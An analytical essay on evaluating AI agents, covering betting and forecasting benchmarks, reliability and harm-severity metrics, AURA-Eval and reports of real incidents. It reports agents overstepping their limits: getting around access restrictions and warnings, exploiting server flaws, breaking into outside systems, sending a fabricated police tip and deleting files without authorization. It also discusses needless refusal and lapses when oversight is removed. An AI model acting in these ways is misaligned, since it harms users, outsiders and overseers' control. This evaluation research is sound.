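Only 3 of the 25 runs made money, and 6 ended in ruin. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single ruined run makes a model's average log reward meaningless. The mean return avoids this problem but understates how bad ruin is. A model that doubled its money in one run and lost everything in another would have a mean return of zero.

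The agents had to place at least one bet per matchday, but it could be as small as a penny. An agent that bet one penny each time would lose at most £1.20 over the season, or about 0.5%, which is better than the average result of every model in the table. Betting this way is equivalent to always abstaining in the question-answering tests.

### Bad forecasts and bad staking

Grady and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to forecasts that were worse than the market's. For example, on the first matchday of one Claude Opus 4.6 run, the agent's model gave newly promoted Burnley a 40.1% chance of beating Manchester City, while the odds implied 12.5%. The full Kelly stake would have been 32% of the bankroll. The agent staked a quarter of that, added two smaller bets on the same match, and lost £28 of its £220 when all three lost. An agent that bets wherever it disagrees most with the market will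 tend to bet on its own worst forecasts.

Promoted teams caused problems in most runs. Luton had not played in the top division since 1992, so the training data contained none of its matches at that level. In one run, GLM-5 identified this gap and skipped Luton's matches, but it kept betting on the other two promoted teams. Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly found that its model was wrong about promoted teams but still followed the model's predictions.

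Agents also had trouble sizing their bets. In 9 of the 25 runs, the agent used no principled staking rule, and in 7 it wrote code for the Kelly criterion but never used it when betting. In one run, Kimi K2.5 had a correct function for quarter-Kelly stakes but, after repeated tool-call errors, accidentally bet 98% of its bankroll on one match. In its profitable run, Gemini 3.1 Pro calculated its stakes from a fixed £200 instead of its current bankroll, so its winnings couldn't compound.

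Individual runs suggest that neither good staking nor good forecasting is enough alone. One GLM-5 run used quarter-Kelly stakes and still went broke on matchday 76, because Kelly staking can't correct bad probabilities. A Kimi K2.5 run won 62.3% of its bets, the highest share of any run, and was up 70% at its peak, but it then abandoned its model in mid-December and finished with £25. The best Claude Opus 4.6 run capped its stakes at 8% of its bankroll and made 21.5%, even though information about the results had leaked into its model's test on past data and inflated the return in that test to 9,858%.

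The models couldn't expect a profit because of their forecasts, but the size of their losses depended on how much they staked. In one run, GPT-5.4 found that its log loss was 0.974, compared with 0.971 for the market, and switched to penny bets for 60% of matchdays. The Kelly criterion recommends this for an agent without an edge, but the agent has to know that it has none.

Few agents made such changes. In 7 runs, the agent never retrained its forecasting model even though new results arrived after every matchday. In one run, GLM-5 wrote three critiques of its own strategy that correctly identified the causes of its losses, but it didn't fix those causes. Runs with full adaptation lost 11.1% on average, while those with none lost 70.0%. But stronger models adapted more often, so adaptation may explain only part of this gap.

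### How much one season can show

All 25 runs covered the same matches, so they shared the same unexpected results. The ranking of the best two models may depend on a single bet. In its best run, GPT-5.4 staked £8.64 at decimal odds of 10 on a match between Arsenal and Aston Villa, and won. The £77.76 profit was more than the run's final profit of about £75. If that bet had lost and the agent had made the same later bets, each at 8% of its bankroll, the run would have ended down 28%. GPT-5.4's average would then have been about −20%, well behind Claude Opus 4.6.

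The order of these two models has already changed once. The first version of the benchmark, which Ars Technica's *AI models are terrible at betting on soccer* (2026) covered in April, included eight models. With three runs each, Claude Opus 4.6 came first with a loss of 11% and GPT-5.4 lost 13.6%, according to Developments Today's *A new benchmark puts model reasoning into an unforgiving setting*. Grady and colleagues later ran each model five times, but a run costs about $2,000 for a model like GPT-5.4, so adding many more would be expensive.

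Even a profitable season would be weak evidence of skill. An agent with an expected profit of 5% on even-odds bets of equal size needs about 1,600 bets, or more than four seasons of betting on every match, before its expected profit is two standard errors above zero. The human results are also weak evidence. A person with two years' experience with football models spent a week on the task and made 5.1% from 39 bets, but that person's own probabilities implied a 38% chance of losing money. An AI researcher new to betting lost 4.3%.

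The bookmaker's margin also makes the task harder. The probabilities implied by the odds add up to about 105.3%, so a bettor with no edge loses about 5% of every stake. For the 55% bet at even odds, this margin would halve the Kelly stake and cut growth from 0.50% to 0.11% per bet. Grady and colleagues argue that the margin doesn't invalidate their results because the models typically lost more than 10%. But the margin applies to every bet, so an agent that placed 115 bets, GPT-5.4's average, at 2% of its starting bankroll each would expect to lose almost 12% to the margin alone. The best two models' losses are therefore consistent with having no edge and staking too much, while the other three did far worse.

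The models may also have remembered the results, because the season ended before their training did. GPT-5.4 wrote during one run that it knew Burnley had lost 3–0 to Manchester City. The agents were told to use a rule-based strategy or lose their entire bankroll, and Grady and colleagues saw no sign of cheating. Using remembered results would have improved the returns, so memory can't easily explain the losses. Memory would be a much bigger problem if a future model made a profit, because it could explain the profit.

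There is some evidence that the agents could have done better with the same data. Grady and colleagues had experts write a 52-point checklist of good practice. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 26.5% on it, and the experienced human scored 73.1%. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the checklist, its score rose to 55.0% and its average loss over three runs fell to 0.7%. That loss is close to the result of betting pennies, so the checklist may have helped it avoid losses more than find profitable bets.

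### Betting on matches after training

A test on future events avoids the memory problem. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) had four AI assistants forecast all 104 matches, each about 24 hours ahead. The assistants could search the web. For each match, they gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and each could stake up to $100 of virtual money. This limit reset for every match, so losses didn't compound and ruin was impossible.

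| | Brier score | ECE | Log loss | Bets | Total staked | Profit | Return on stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.471 | 0.116 | 0.806 | 73 | $1,519 | −$275 | −18.1% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 0.473 | 0.111 | 0.814 | 55 | $1,471 | +$118 | +8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.483 | 0.068 | 0.820 | 103 | $8,660 | +$322 | +3.7% |
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 0.471 | 0.097 | 0.803 | 104 | $6,305 | +$650 | +10.3% |
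| Betting market | 0.469 | – | 0.807 | – | – | – | – |

The Brier score here adds up the squared errors for all three outcomes, so its values are higher than in the earlier two-outcome examples. The assistants all agreed on the most likely result in 92% of matches, and none had a better Brier score than the market. Their returns differed much more than their forecasts. Claude had a slightly better log loss than the market but was the only assistant to lose money. Gemini had the best ECE but the worst Brier score.

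Much of the difference came from how the assistants turned similar probabilities into bets. Grok's stakes rose with its confidence (correlation 0.85). Claude cited the market's odds in every forecast but made 58% of its bets against the market's favourite, and it tended to stake more when it was less confident. Betting on an outsider can be sensible if the odds are generous enough, so this doesn't prove Claude's strategy was bad.

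Bettors who backed favourites were lucky, because sides with about a 62% chance at market odds won 78% of the time. Staking $100 on the favourite in every match would have made $1,041, more than any of the assistants made. If Claude's 73 stakes had been equal, a return of −18% would be only a little over one standard error below zero. Ding and colleagues conclude that betting against the market was unprofitable for all four assistants, but their results show that Grok made 33% on its five such bets, which are too few to support either view.

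The return on separate stakes is also a poor guide to how an agent would do with a single bankroll. Gemini staked $84 of its $100 on average and made a small profit. If it had staked 84% of one bankroll each time, every loss would have left it with 16% of its money. At its average odds, it would have needed more than four wins to recover from each loss, but it won only 65 bets and lost 38. It would have lost nearly all its money long before the final. Gemini might have staked less if it had known its losses would carry over, but this test can't show whether it would have.

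Because the data include every forecast and every stake, an evaluator can apply one staking rule to all four sets of forecasts and see how much of the difference remains. This separates forecasting from staking more cleanly than KellyBench, in which each agent's forecasts, stakes and bankroll affect one another throughout the season.

### Parity with people and an edge over the market

These tests used models from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and AI forecasting has improved quickly. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the latest comparison by the forecasting site Metaculus, published in December. A team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is not a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. The near tie applies only to the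 best bots as a group, since professionals still held the top four places in the individual ranking and beat a team of all 274 bots by 12 points.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion about another test, which compares AI systems with people who have an exceptional forecasting record. But parity with people doesn't imply a profit. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and the forecasters see the market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026. Among those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the price they had been shown, and none beat it after correcting for multiple comparisons. The median superforecaster prediction came close but didn't beat it either. A system that matches the best human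 forecasters may therefore still have no reason to bet, and its forecasting score doesn't show whether it would decline to.

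## Measuring severity and irreversibility in agents that use tools

An agent that edits files, sends messages and changes database records can cause harm that has no obvious price, unlike a betting agent, whose losses are all in money. An evaluator therefore has to decide how bad each mistake is. A success rate can't reflect that judgement because it counts every failure equally. An agent that fails five of 100 office tasks by writing a date in the wrong format scores 95%, and so does one that makes that mistake in four tasks and deletes the customer database in another.

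A success rate can also miss harm in runs that succeed, because many tests check only the result the user asked for. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test that places a user's own changes in the agent's workspace and checks whether the agent overwrites them. GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship model, left the changes alone in 83% of tasks. A grader that checked only whether the requested work was correct would miss the damage in the other 17%. Sol both protected the changes and did the work correctly in 44% of tasks.

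### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues take four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and split them into twelve metrics. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metrics | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, use of resources | Repeat each task and compare the runs |
| Robustness | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions | Divide accuracy under the change by normal accuracy, with a cap of 1 |
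| Predictability | Calibration, AUROC, Brier score | Ask the agent for its confidence after each task |
| Safety | Compliance, harm severity | Have a language model check each run for broken constraints |

The evaluation covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks were 165 general assistant problems from a benchmark called GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but 24 contained errors and were left out. The protocol calls for five runs of each task, five rewordings of its instructions, and a test in which tools fail 20% of the time.

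Outcome consistency shows why repeated runs matter. If *p̂*ₜ is the share of runs in which the agent completes task *t*, the metric is the average over all tasks of

$$(2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$$

A task contributes 1 if all five runs end the same way, 0.36 if one differs, and 0.04 if the split is three to two. An agent that always completes eight of ten tasks and never completes the other two has an accuracy of 80% and a consistency of 1. An agent that completes every task in four runs out of five has the same accuracy but a consistency of 0.36. An operator could avoid giving the first agent the two tasks it always fails, but couldn't avoid the second agent's failures this way because it sometimes fails every task. An agent that fails every run also has a consistency of 1, so the metric is meaningful only alongside accuracy.

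The score also depends on the number of runs. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing each task, its consistency score should be 0, but it will average 0.20 with five runs per task and 0.33 with three, because the outcomes of a few runs often agree by chance.

### Reliability and accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months while overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on GAIA. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when someone merely reworded the instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

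The team's online dashboard allows a closer comparison of two models on the airline tasks. These figures come from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*:

| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Predictability (one minus the Brier score) | 0.695 | 0.844 |
| Robustness | 0.922 | 0.973 |
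| **Overall reliability** | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Compliance | 0.949 | 0.936 |
| Harm score | 0.375 | 0.400 |
| **Safety** | 0.968 | 0.962 |

The accuracies and consistency scores fit three runs per task (78 in all), not the five the paper describes. With three runs, a consistency of 0.795 means six of the 26 tasks had mixed results, and 0.829 means five did. So although GPT-5.5 completes many more tasks than GPT-5.2, its results are barely more repeatable.

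Most of the gain in overall reliability comes from predictability, which depends on accuracy more than the paper intends. An agent that always stated its own success rate as its confidence would score 0.761 for predictability at GPT-5.2's accuracy and 0.837 at GPT-5.5's. Higher accuracy alone could therefore account for about half of the rise in predictability from GPT-5.2's 0.695 to GPT-5.5's 0.844, and GPT-5.5's score is only slightly above that of the constant forecast. The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy also depends partly on the scale, because both models already had a perfect score for handling tool faults and that part of the average could not rise.

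### An average of harms

The two safety metrics separate how often an agent breaks a constraint from how bad the violations are. Compliance is the share of runs without a violation. For each run with one, a language model grades the worst violation as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1.0), and the harm score is one minus the average grade. The combined score is

$$S = 1 - (1 - S_{\text{compliance}})(1 - S_{\text{harm}})$$

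For GPT-5.5 this is 1 − 0.064 × 0.600 = 0.962.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because violations are a tail phenomenon, as with an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. Including safety as a fourth, equally weighted part would have raised GPT-5.5's overall score from 0.89 to 0.90. They propose treating safety as a hard constraint instead.

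But the same objection applies to the safety score itself. The violation rate times the average severity of a violation is simply the average severity per run, so many small harms can equal a few large ones:

| In 100 runs | Compliance | Harm score | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 low-severity violations | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| 4 high-severity violations | 0.96 | 0 | 0.96 |

The agent in the 99% example would get a safety score of 0.99.

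Reporting compliance and harm separately helps here, but it can still hide differences in severity. GPT-5.5's scores are consistent with five violations in 78 runs, with severity grades that add up to 3.0. Only two combinations give that total: one high and four medium, or two high, one medium and two low. All three published scores are the same for both. If a high-severity violation actually causes a loss of 1,000, a medium one 10 and a low one 1, the total loss is 1,040 for the first combination and 2,012 for the second. Even on the original scale, the 5% CVaR would distinguish them, at 0.63 and 0.70.

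The harm score, where higher is better, can also get worse when an agent improves. Suppose an agent commits eight low-severity and two high-severity violations in 100 runs, which gives a harm score of 0.60. If its developer fixes all eight low-severity violations, the score falls to 0, because only the high-severity violations are left to average.

Counting violations at each severity level would avoid these problems, and the paper plots such counts for the airline tasks. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violations. The newest models broke constraints much less often, although Princeton's *Key Findings* notes that severe violations persist. With 78 runs per model, differences between good models are mostly noise. GPT-5.5's violation rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 14%, even if the three runs of each task were independent. Its safety score is lower than GPT-5.2's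 by the equivalent of one medium-severity violation.

### What a severity scale should include

A three-level scale limits how much more one harm can count than another. A wrongly refunded ticket and a deleted reservation system could both be rated high, each with only four times the weight of a trivial slip. The choice of weights matters little when all the harms are similar in size, but it can determine the result when one harm is thousands of times larger than the rest.

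OpenAI's scale for coding agents runs from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking, switching off monitoring or uploading private files to an unapproved service. Level 4 applies only if the action is part of a broader misaligned plan. The top level therefore depends on intent, so an agent that destroyed a company's records by mistake would not reach it. This may suit a developer looking for signs of scheming, but an operator who has set a limit on damage needs a separate scale for consequences.

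How much harm an action does depends heavily on whether someone can undo it. In one case from OpenAI's own use of GPT-5.6 Sol, a user authorized the deletion of three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it cleaned up three others without asking, killing active processes and forcibly removing working copies of code. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one machine might be gone. Work already saved to a repository would have survived the same commands.

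If *D* is the damage from a permanent loss, *r* the chance of a successful recovery and *k* the cost of recovering, then

$$\text{expected loss} = r\,k + (1-r)\,D$$

Suppose losing a folder is a loss of 10,000, and restoring it from a backup is a loss of 50. If the backup works 99% of the time, deleting the folder by mistake has an expected loss of about 150. Without a backup, the loss is 10,000. If deleting the right folder is worth 10 and asking the user first is worth 0, the decision threshold from the first section is 94% with the backup and 99.9% without it. An agent that is 97% sure should therefore delete the folder if there is a backup and ask first if there isn't. A test that labels both deletions "high severity" can't show whether the agent accounts for the backup.

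### Changing one risk factor at a time

Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026), in *AURA-Eval*, test whether agents respond to such differences. They started with 157 recorded agent runs in which an ordinary request led to a risk without any attacker. They cut each recording off at a decision point, either where the risk first appears or just before the agent acts on it, and asked the model under test for its next thought and action. Then they rewrote the scenarios to change one of six risk factors while keeping the task as similar as possible:

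| Risk factor | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Harm intensity | A scheduling error | Leaked credentials |
| Scale | One recipient | All employees |
| Target susceptibility | A tech-savvy adult | A child |
| System dependency | A personal draft | A company-wide email template |
| Oversight | A mandatory confirmation prompt | Automatic execution without review |
| Reversibility | A file in the recycle bin | Confidential information made public |

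In one example, a user asks an agent to shut down a computer at midnight. In the original version, the computer is running a video editor, and in the altered version, it is running an intensive care monitor.

The researchers tested 20 models on the final set of 1,249 items. When directly fulfilling the request was unsafe, the models acted unsafely most often on variations in oversight (60% on average) and scale (57%), and least often on variations in harm intensity (38%). These averages cover different scenarios, because not every scenario allows every change, so they don't show that models handle harm intensity better than scale.

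Comparing each altered scenario with its original gives clearer evidence. Of 86 cases in which a model had acted safely on the original, 45 (52.3%) became unsafe when the researchers removed review before execution. When they changed the scale, 14 of 78 (17.9%) became unsafe. Some of these reversals are probably due to chance, since a model that acted safely once might not do so again on the same scenario. But chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap between the two factors.

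The oversight result is worrying because a rational agent should be more careful when nobody will catch its mistakes. In one case, models at first waited for confirmation before sending customers' personal data outside the company. When the user had approved sharing in advance and was no longer available, they sent the data. They may have relied on asking for permission to stay safe and had no good alternative when they couldn't ask. Prior approval also makes sharing look more legitimate, so the two scenarios may have differed in more than oversight.

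### Telling caution from needless refusal

An agent that refuses every request never does anything unsafe. To keep such an agent from winning, Shang and colleagues write pairs of scenarios with the same underlying goal. Let *F* be the set of actions that carry out the request and *S* the set that avoid the risk. A safe path exists if some action belongs to both sets:

$$\text{safe path: } F \cap S \ne \emptyset \qquad\qquad \text{no safe path: } F \cap S = \emptyset$$

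A home agent might be asked to turn off devices to save power. If the user's wording allows the refrigerator and security camera to stay on, the agent can carry out the request safely. If the user insists on turning off everything, the agent has to object, ask or suggest something else, none of which counts as carrying out the request.

Invented results for three simple agents show why the test needs both versions:

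| Agent | Unsafe when a safe path exists | Unsafe when none exists | Refuses when a safe path exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Carries out everything | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| Uses a safe path if there is one and otherwise suggests an alternative | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The test needs both kinds of scenario, because the agent that refuses everything would look perfect if every scenario had no safe path, and the agent that carries out everything would look fairly safe if every scenario had one. The last column requires a separate label for what the agent did, because the test counts a needless refusal as a safe action.

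The real results differed widely between groups of models:

| Models | Unsafe when a safe path exists | Unsafe when none exists |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 5.4–7.4% | 26.8–40.0% |
| General open-weight | 12.0–21.5% | 57.9–82.6% |

All 20 models were unsafe more often when no safe path existed, both overall and in the 408 matched pairs. Part of this gap follows from the definitions, since doing the task is always unsafe when no safe path exists. Frontier models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, avoided the risk in at least 60% of those cases, which is more informative than the gap itself. Their most common response was to propose an alternative. They rarely refused when a safe path existed, whereas open-weight models tuned for safety refused more often than other open-weight models.

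When Llama-3.1-8B spelled out the future consequences in its reasoning, about half of its actions were still unsafe.

A single unsafe-action rate therefore depends on the mix of scenarios. An agent that acts unsafely in 6% of scenarios with a safe path and 33% of those without one would score 19.5% on an even mix, but 8.7% if nine out of ten scenarios had a safe path. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of the rate in deployment, because the mix there is usually unknown.

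The test also stops after one decision, so it can't show whether an agent would notice its mistake on the next step and repair the damage, or make things worse. The scenarios vary in severity and reversibility, but the test grades each action only as safe or unsafe. The unsafe rate therefore gives wrongly shutting down a video editor the same weight as wrongly shutting down a medical monitor.

### How far to trust the judges

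Both studies rely on language models to decide what counts as a violation, which Rabanser and colleagues list as a limitation of their safety scores. For example, if the judge had graded one of GPT-5.5's high-severity violations as medium, the model's safety score in the earlier table would have equalled GPT-5.2's.

Shang and colleagues compared their judges with three people, who labelled each of 84 actions as safe or unsafe and agreed with one another 88.9% of the time. A panel of five judges matched the human label on 66 of the 84 actions, or 78.6%. When all five judges agreed, they matched it 97.4% of the time. The researchers deliberately included cases that divided the judges, so the panel may do better on typical items. For the main results, they used a cheaper panel of three models, which was about as accurate in the validation tests.

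Judge errors matter most when the true rate is low. If a judge misses a share *m* of unsafe actions and wrongly flags a share *f* of safe ones, a true rate *p* produces an observed rate of

$$p\,(1-m) + (1-p)\,f$$

With *m* = 10% and *f* = 5%, a true rate of 1% would appear as 5.9%, while a true rate of 33% would still appear as 33%. The frontier models' 5–7% could therefore be mostly false alarms, but false alarms at this rate couldn't account for the 27–40%. However, the judge's error rates might differ between the two kinds of scenario.

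The three judges came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which also made some of the models being tested. Replacing any judge that had the same developer as the model it was grading changed the share of safe actions by at most two percentage points, so favouritism probably isn't a serious problem. Errors that all three judges share would be harder to find, especially since language models also helped to write and check the scenarios.

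Ordinary code can detect some harms, such as deleted records or wrong charges, by comparing a database before and after a run. Evaluators can then reserve judges and a sample of human reviews for questions such as whether a message was misleading.

### Destructive actions in system cards

AI companies publish similar rates in their models' system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of third-party notes on the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives destructive-action rates for Claude models.

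| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive actions in simulated workplaces | GPT-5.6 Sol: 2.9% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.0% |
| Any misaligned outcome in the same workplaces | GPT-5.6 Sol: 18.8% | GPT-6 Astra: 3.4% |
| Working around a warning or access restriction | GPT-5.6 Sol: 64% | GPT-6 Astra: 19% |
| Failures in a test of destructive actions | Claude Opus 4.5: 25.0% | Claude Mythos Preview: 0.8% |
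| Destructive actions after a prefilled start | Claude Opus 4.6: 40–48% | Claude Mythos Preview: 18–25% |

The later models are clearly better, but a single model's rate varies widely between tests. Mythos Preview's rate was 0.8% in one test and 18–25% in another, where the evaluators had supplied the beginning of its output. Every task in OpenAI's simulated workplaces had a safe route to completion, so they are comparable to the easier half of AURA-Eval. The test of warnings begins after the agent has hit a barrier, so it is closer to the harder half. Astra's failure rate on that test was more than five times its rate in the simulated workplaces, though OpenAI notes that most of those situations had low stakes.

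Instructions also change the results. OpenAI normally gives its agents a policy on when to ask for confirmation. With this policy, Sol's rate of unauthorized transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4% and Astra's from 6.8% to 4.3%. These rates don't distinguish small transactions from large ones, so an operator would also want the amounts.

Rates from monitoring real use are far lower. Anthropic reports that one kind of unwanted action by Claude Mythos 5.1 occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. But a completion is only one response. If completions were independent, a rate of 0.01% would give about a 2% chance of at least one such action in a run of 200.

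### Incidents on real systems

On October 9, 2026, the company published Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The report describes four kinds of behaviour:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data;
- using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a web tool.

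Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a homicide tip in which it claimed to recall someone "matching the description in the area". *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) describes the tip as invented.

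Anthropic says that the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, but an evaluator should also grade the harm that the agent's actions could have caused. An agent that sends police a false tip has taken the same action whether they ignore it or question an innocent person because of it. Grading only the actual harm would give the agent credit for the police's caution.

More serious cases came from cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four because it left out a set of transcripts of runs with internet access. A wider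 search of 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and had no cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. At that rate, ten independent runs would have had a 90% chance of including at least one such action.

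The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 deleted user files in a handful of cases when it ran with full access and no sandbox. While trying to redefine a temporary directory, it wiped the user's home directory. OpenAI called this an honest mistake by the model.

### Which tests would have given warning

Some tests did show warning signs. The GPT-5.6 card reported the overwriting of planted user data, described the deletion on the wrong virtual machines, and found that Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5. According to Anthropic's card for Mythos 5, the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals.

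The warnings didn't show when such behaviour would reach a real system. For a given kind of harm,

$$\text{expected incidents} = N \times P(\text{situation}) \times P(\text{unsafe action} \mid \text{situation}) \times P(\text{nothing stops it})$$

where *N* is the number of runs. AURA-Eval and most of the system-card tests estimate the middle probability, the chance of an unsafe action once the situation arises. Suppose an agent does 100,000 runs a day, one in 10,000 has no safe path, and the agent acts unsafely in a third of those. It would then cause about three incidents a day if nothing stopped it, and about one every three days if a safeguard blocked 90% of them. In the cybersecurity incidents, the configuration error removed a barrier that the evaluators were counting on.

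| Incident | Test most likely to reveal the behaviour | What the test would leave unknown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 deletes home directories | Overwriting of planted user data | How often the slip occurs without a sandbox |
| Claude gets around a token or fee | Response to warnings and access restrictions | Which real sites it would affect |
| Claude sends a false police tip | A form with no truthful way to complete it | Whether anyone would act on the tip |
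| Claude enters other organizations' systems | A planted target outside the permitted area | Whether the isolation works |

The τ-bench safety score would probably have missed all four. Its constraints concern unauthorized changes to bookings, wrong amounts, identity checks and attempts to get around the airline's policy, so it doesn't cover harm to outsiders or to a user's computer. A success rate would have been even worse, because it counts an agent as successful if it gets around a fee to find the right answer.

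After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI created a planted-target test by adding off-limits targets to very difficult hacking problems. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked these targets in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that the test covers only two kinds of planted service and provides limited evidence about other tasks.

Deployment simulation comes closest to estimating how often incidents will happen, because it starts from real use. OpenAI takes records of its employees' coding sessions, has the new model continue from a point in each, and simulates the tool outputs so that nothing real is damaged. A monitor then grades the result on the 0–4 scale. The simulation predicted more level 3 actions for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when its staff used Sol. A simulation based on more than 54,000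 tasks produced about 53% fewer flags at level 3 or above for Astra than for Sol.

OpenAI warns that its employees' work differs from its customers', so a sample of internal sessions might include few in which the agent has full access to a personal computer without a backup. Even 54,000 tasks without a particular failure would be consistent with a failure rate of one in 18,000. An operator could get a better estimate by replaying its own tasks in a disposable copy of its system and recording which changes nobody could reverse. The agent should have the same permissions in these tests as in actual use, and the usual human reviewer should sometimes be absent.
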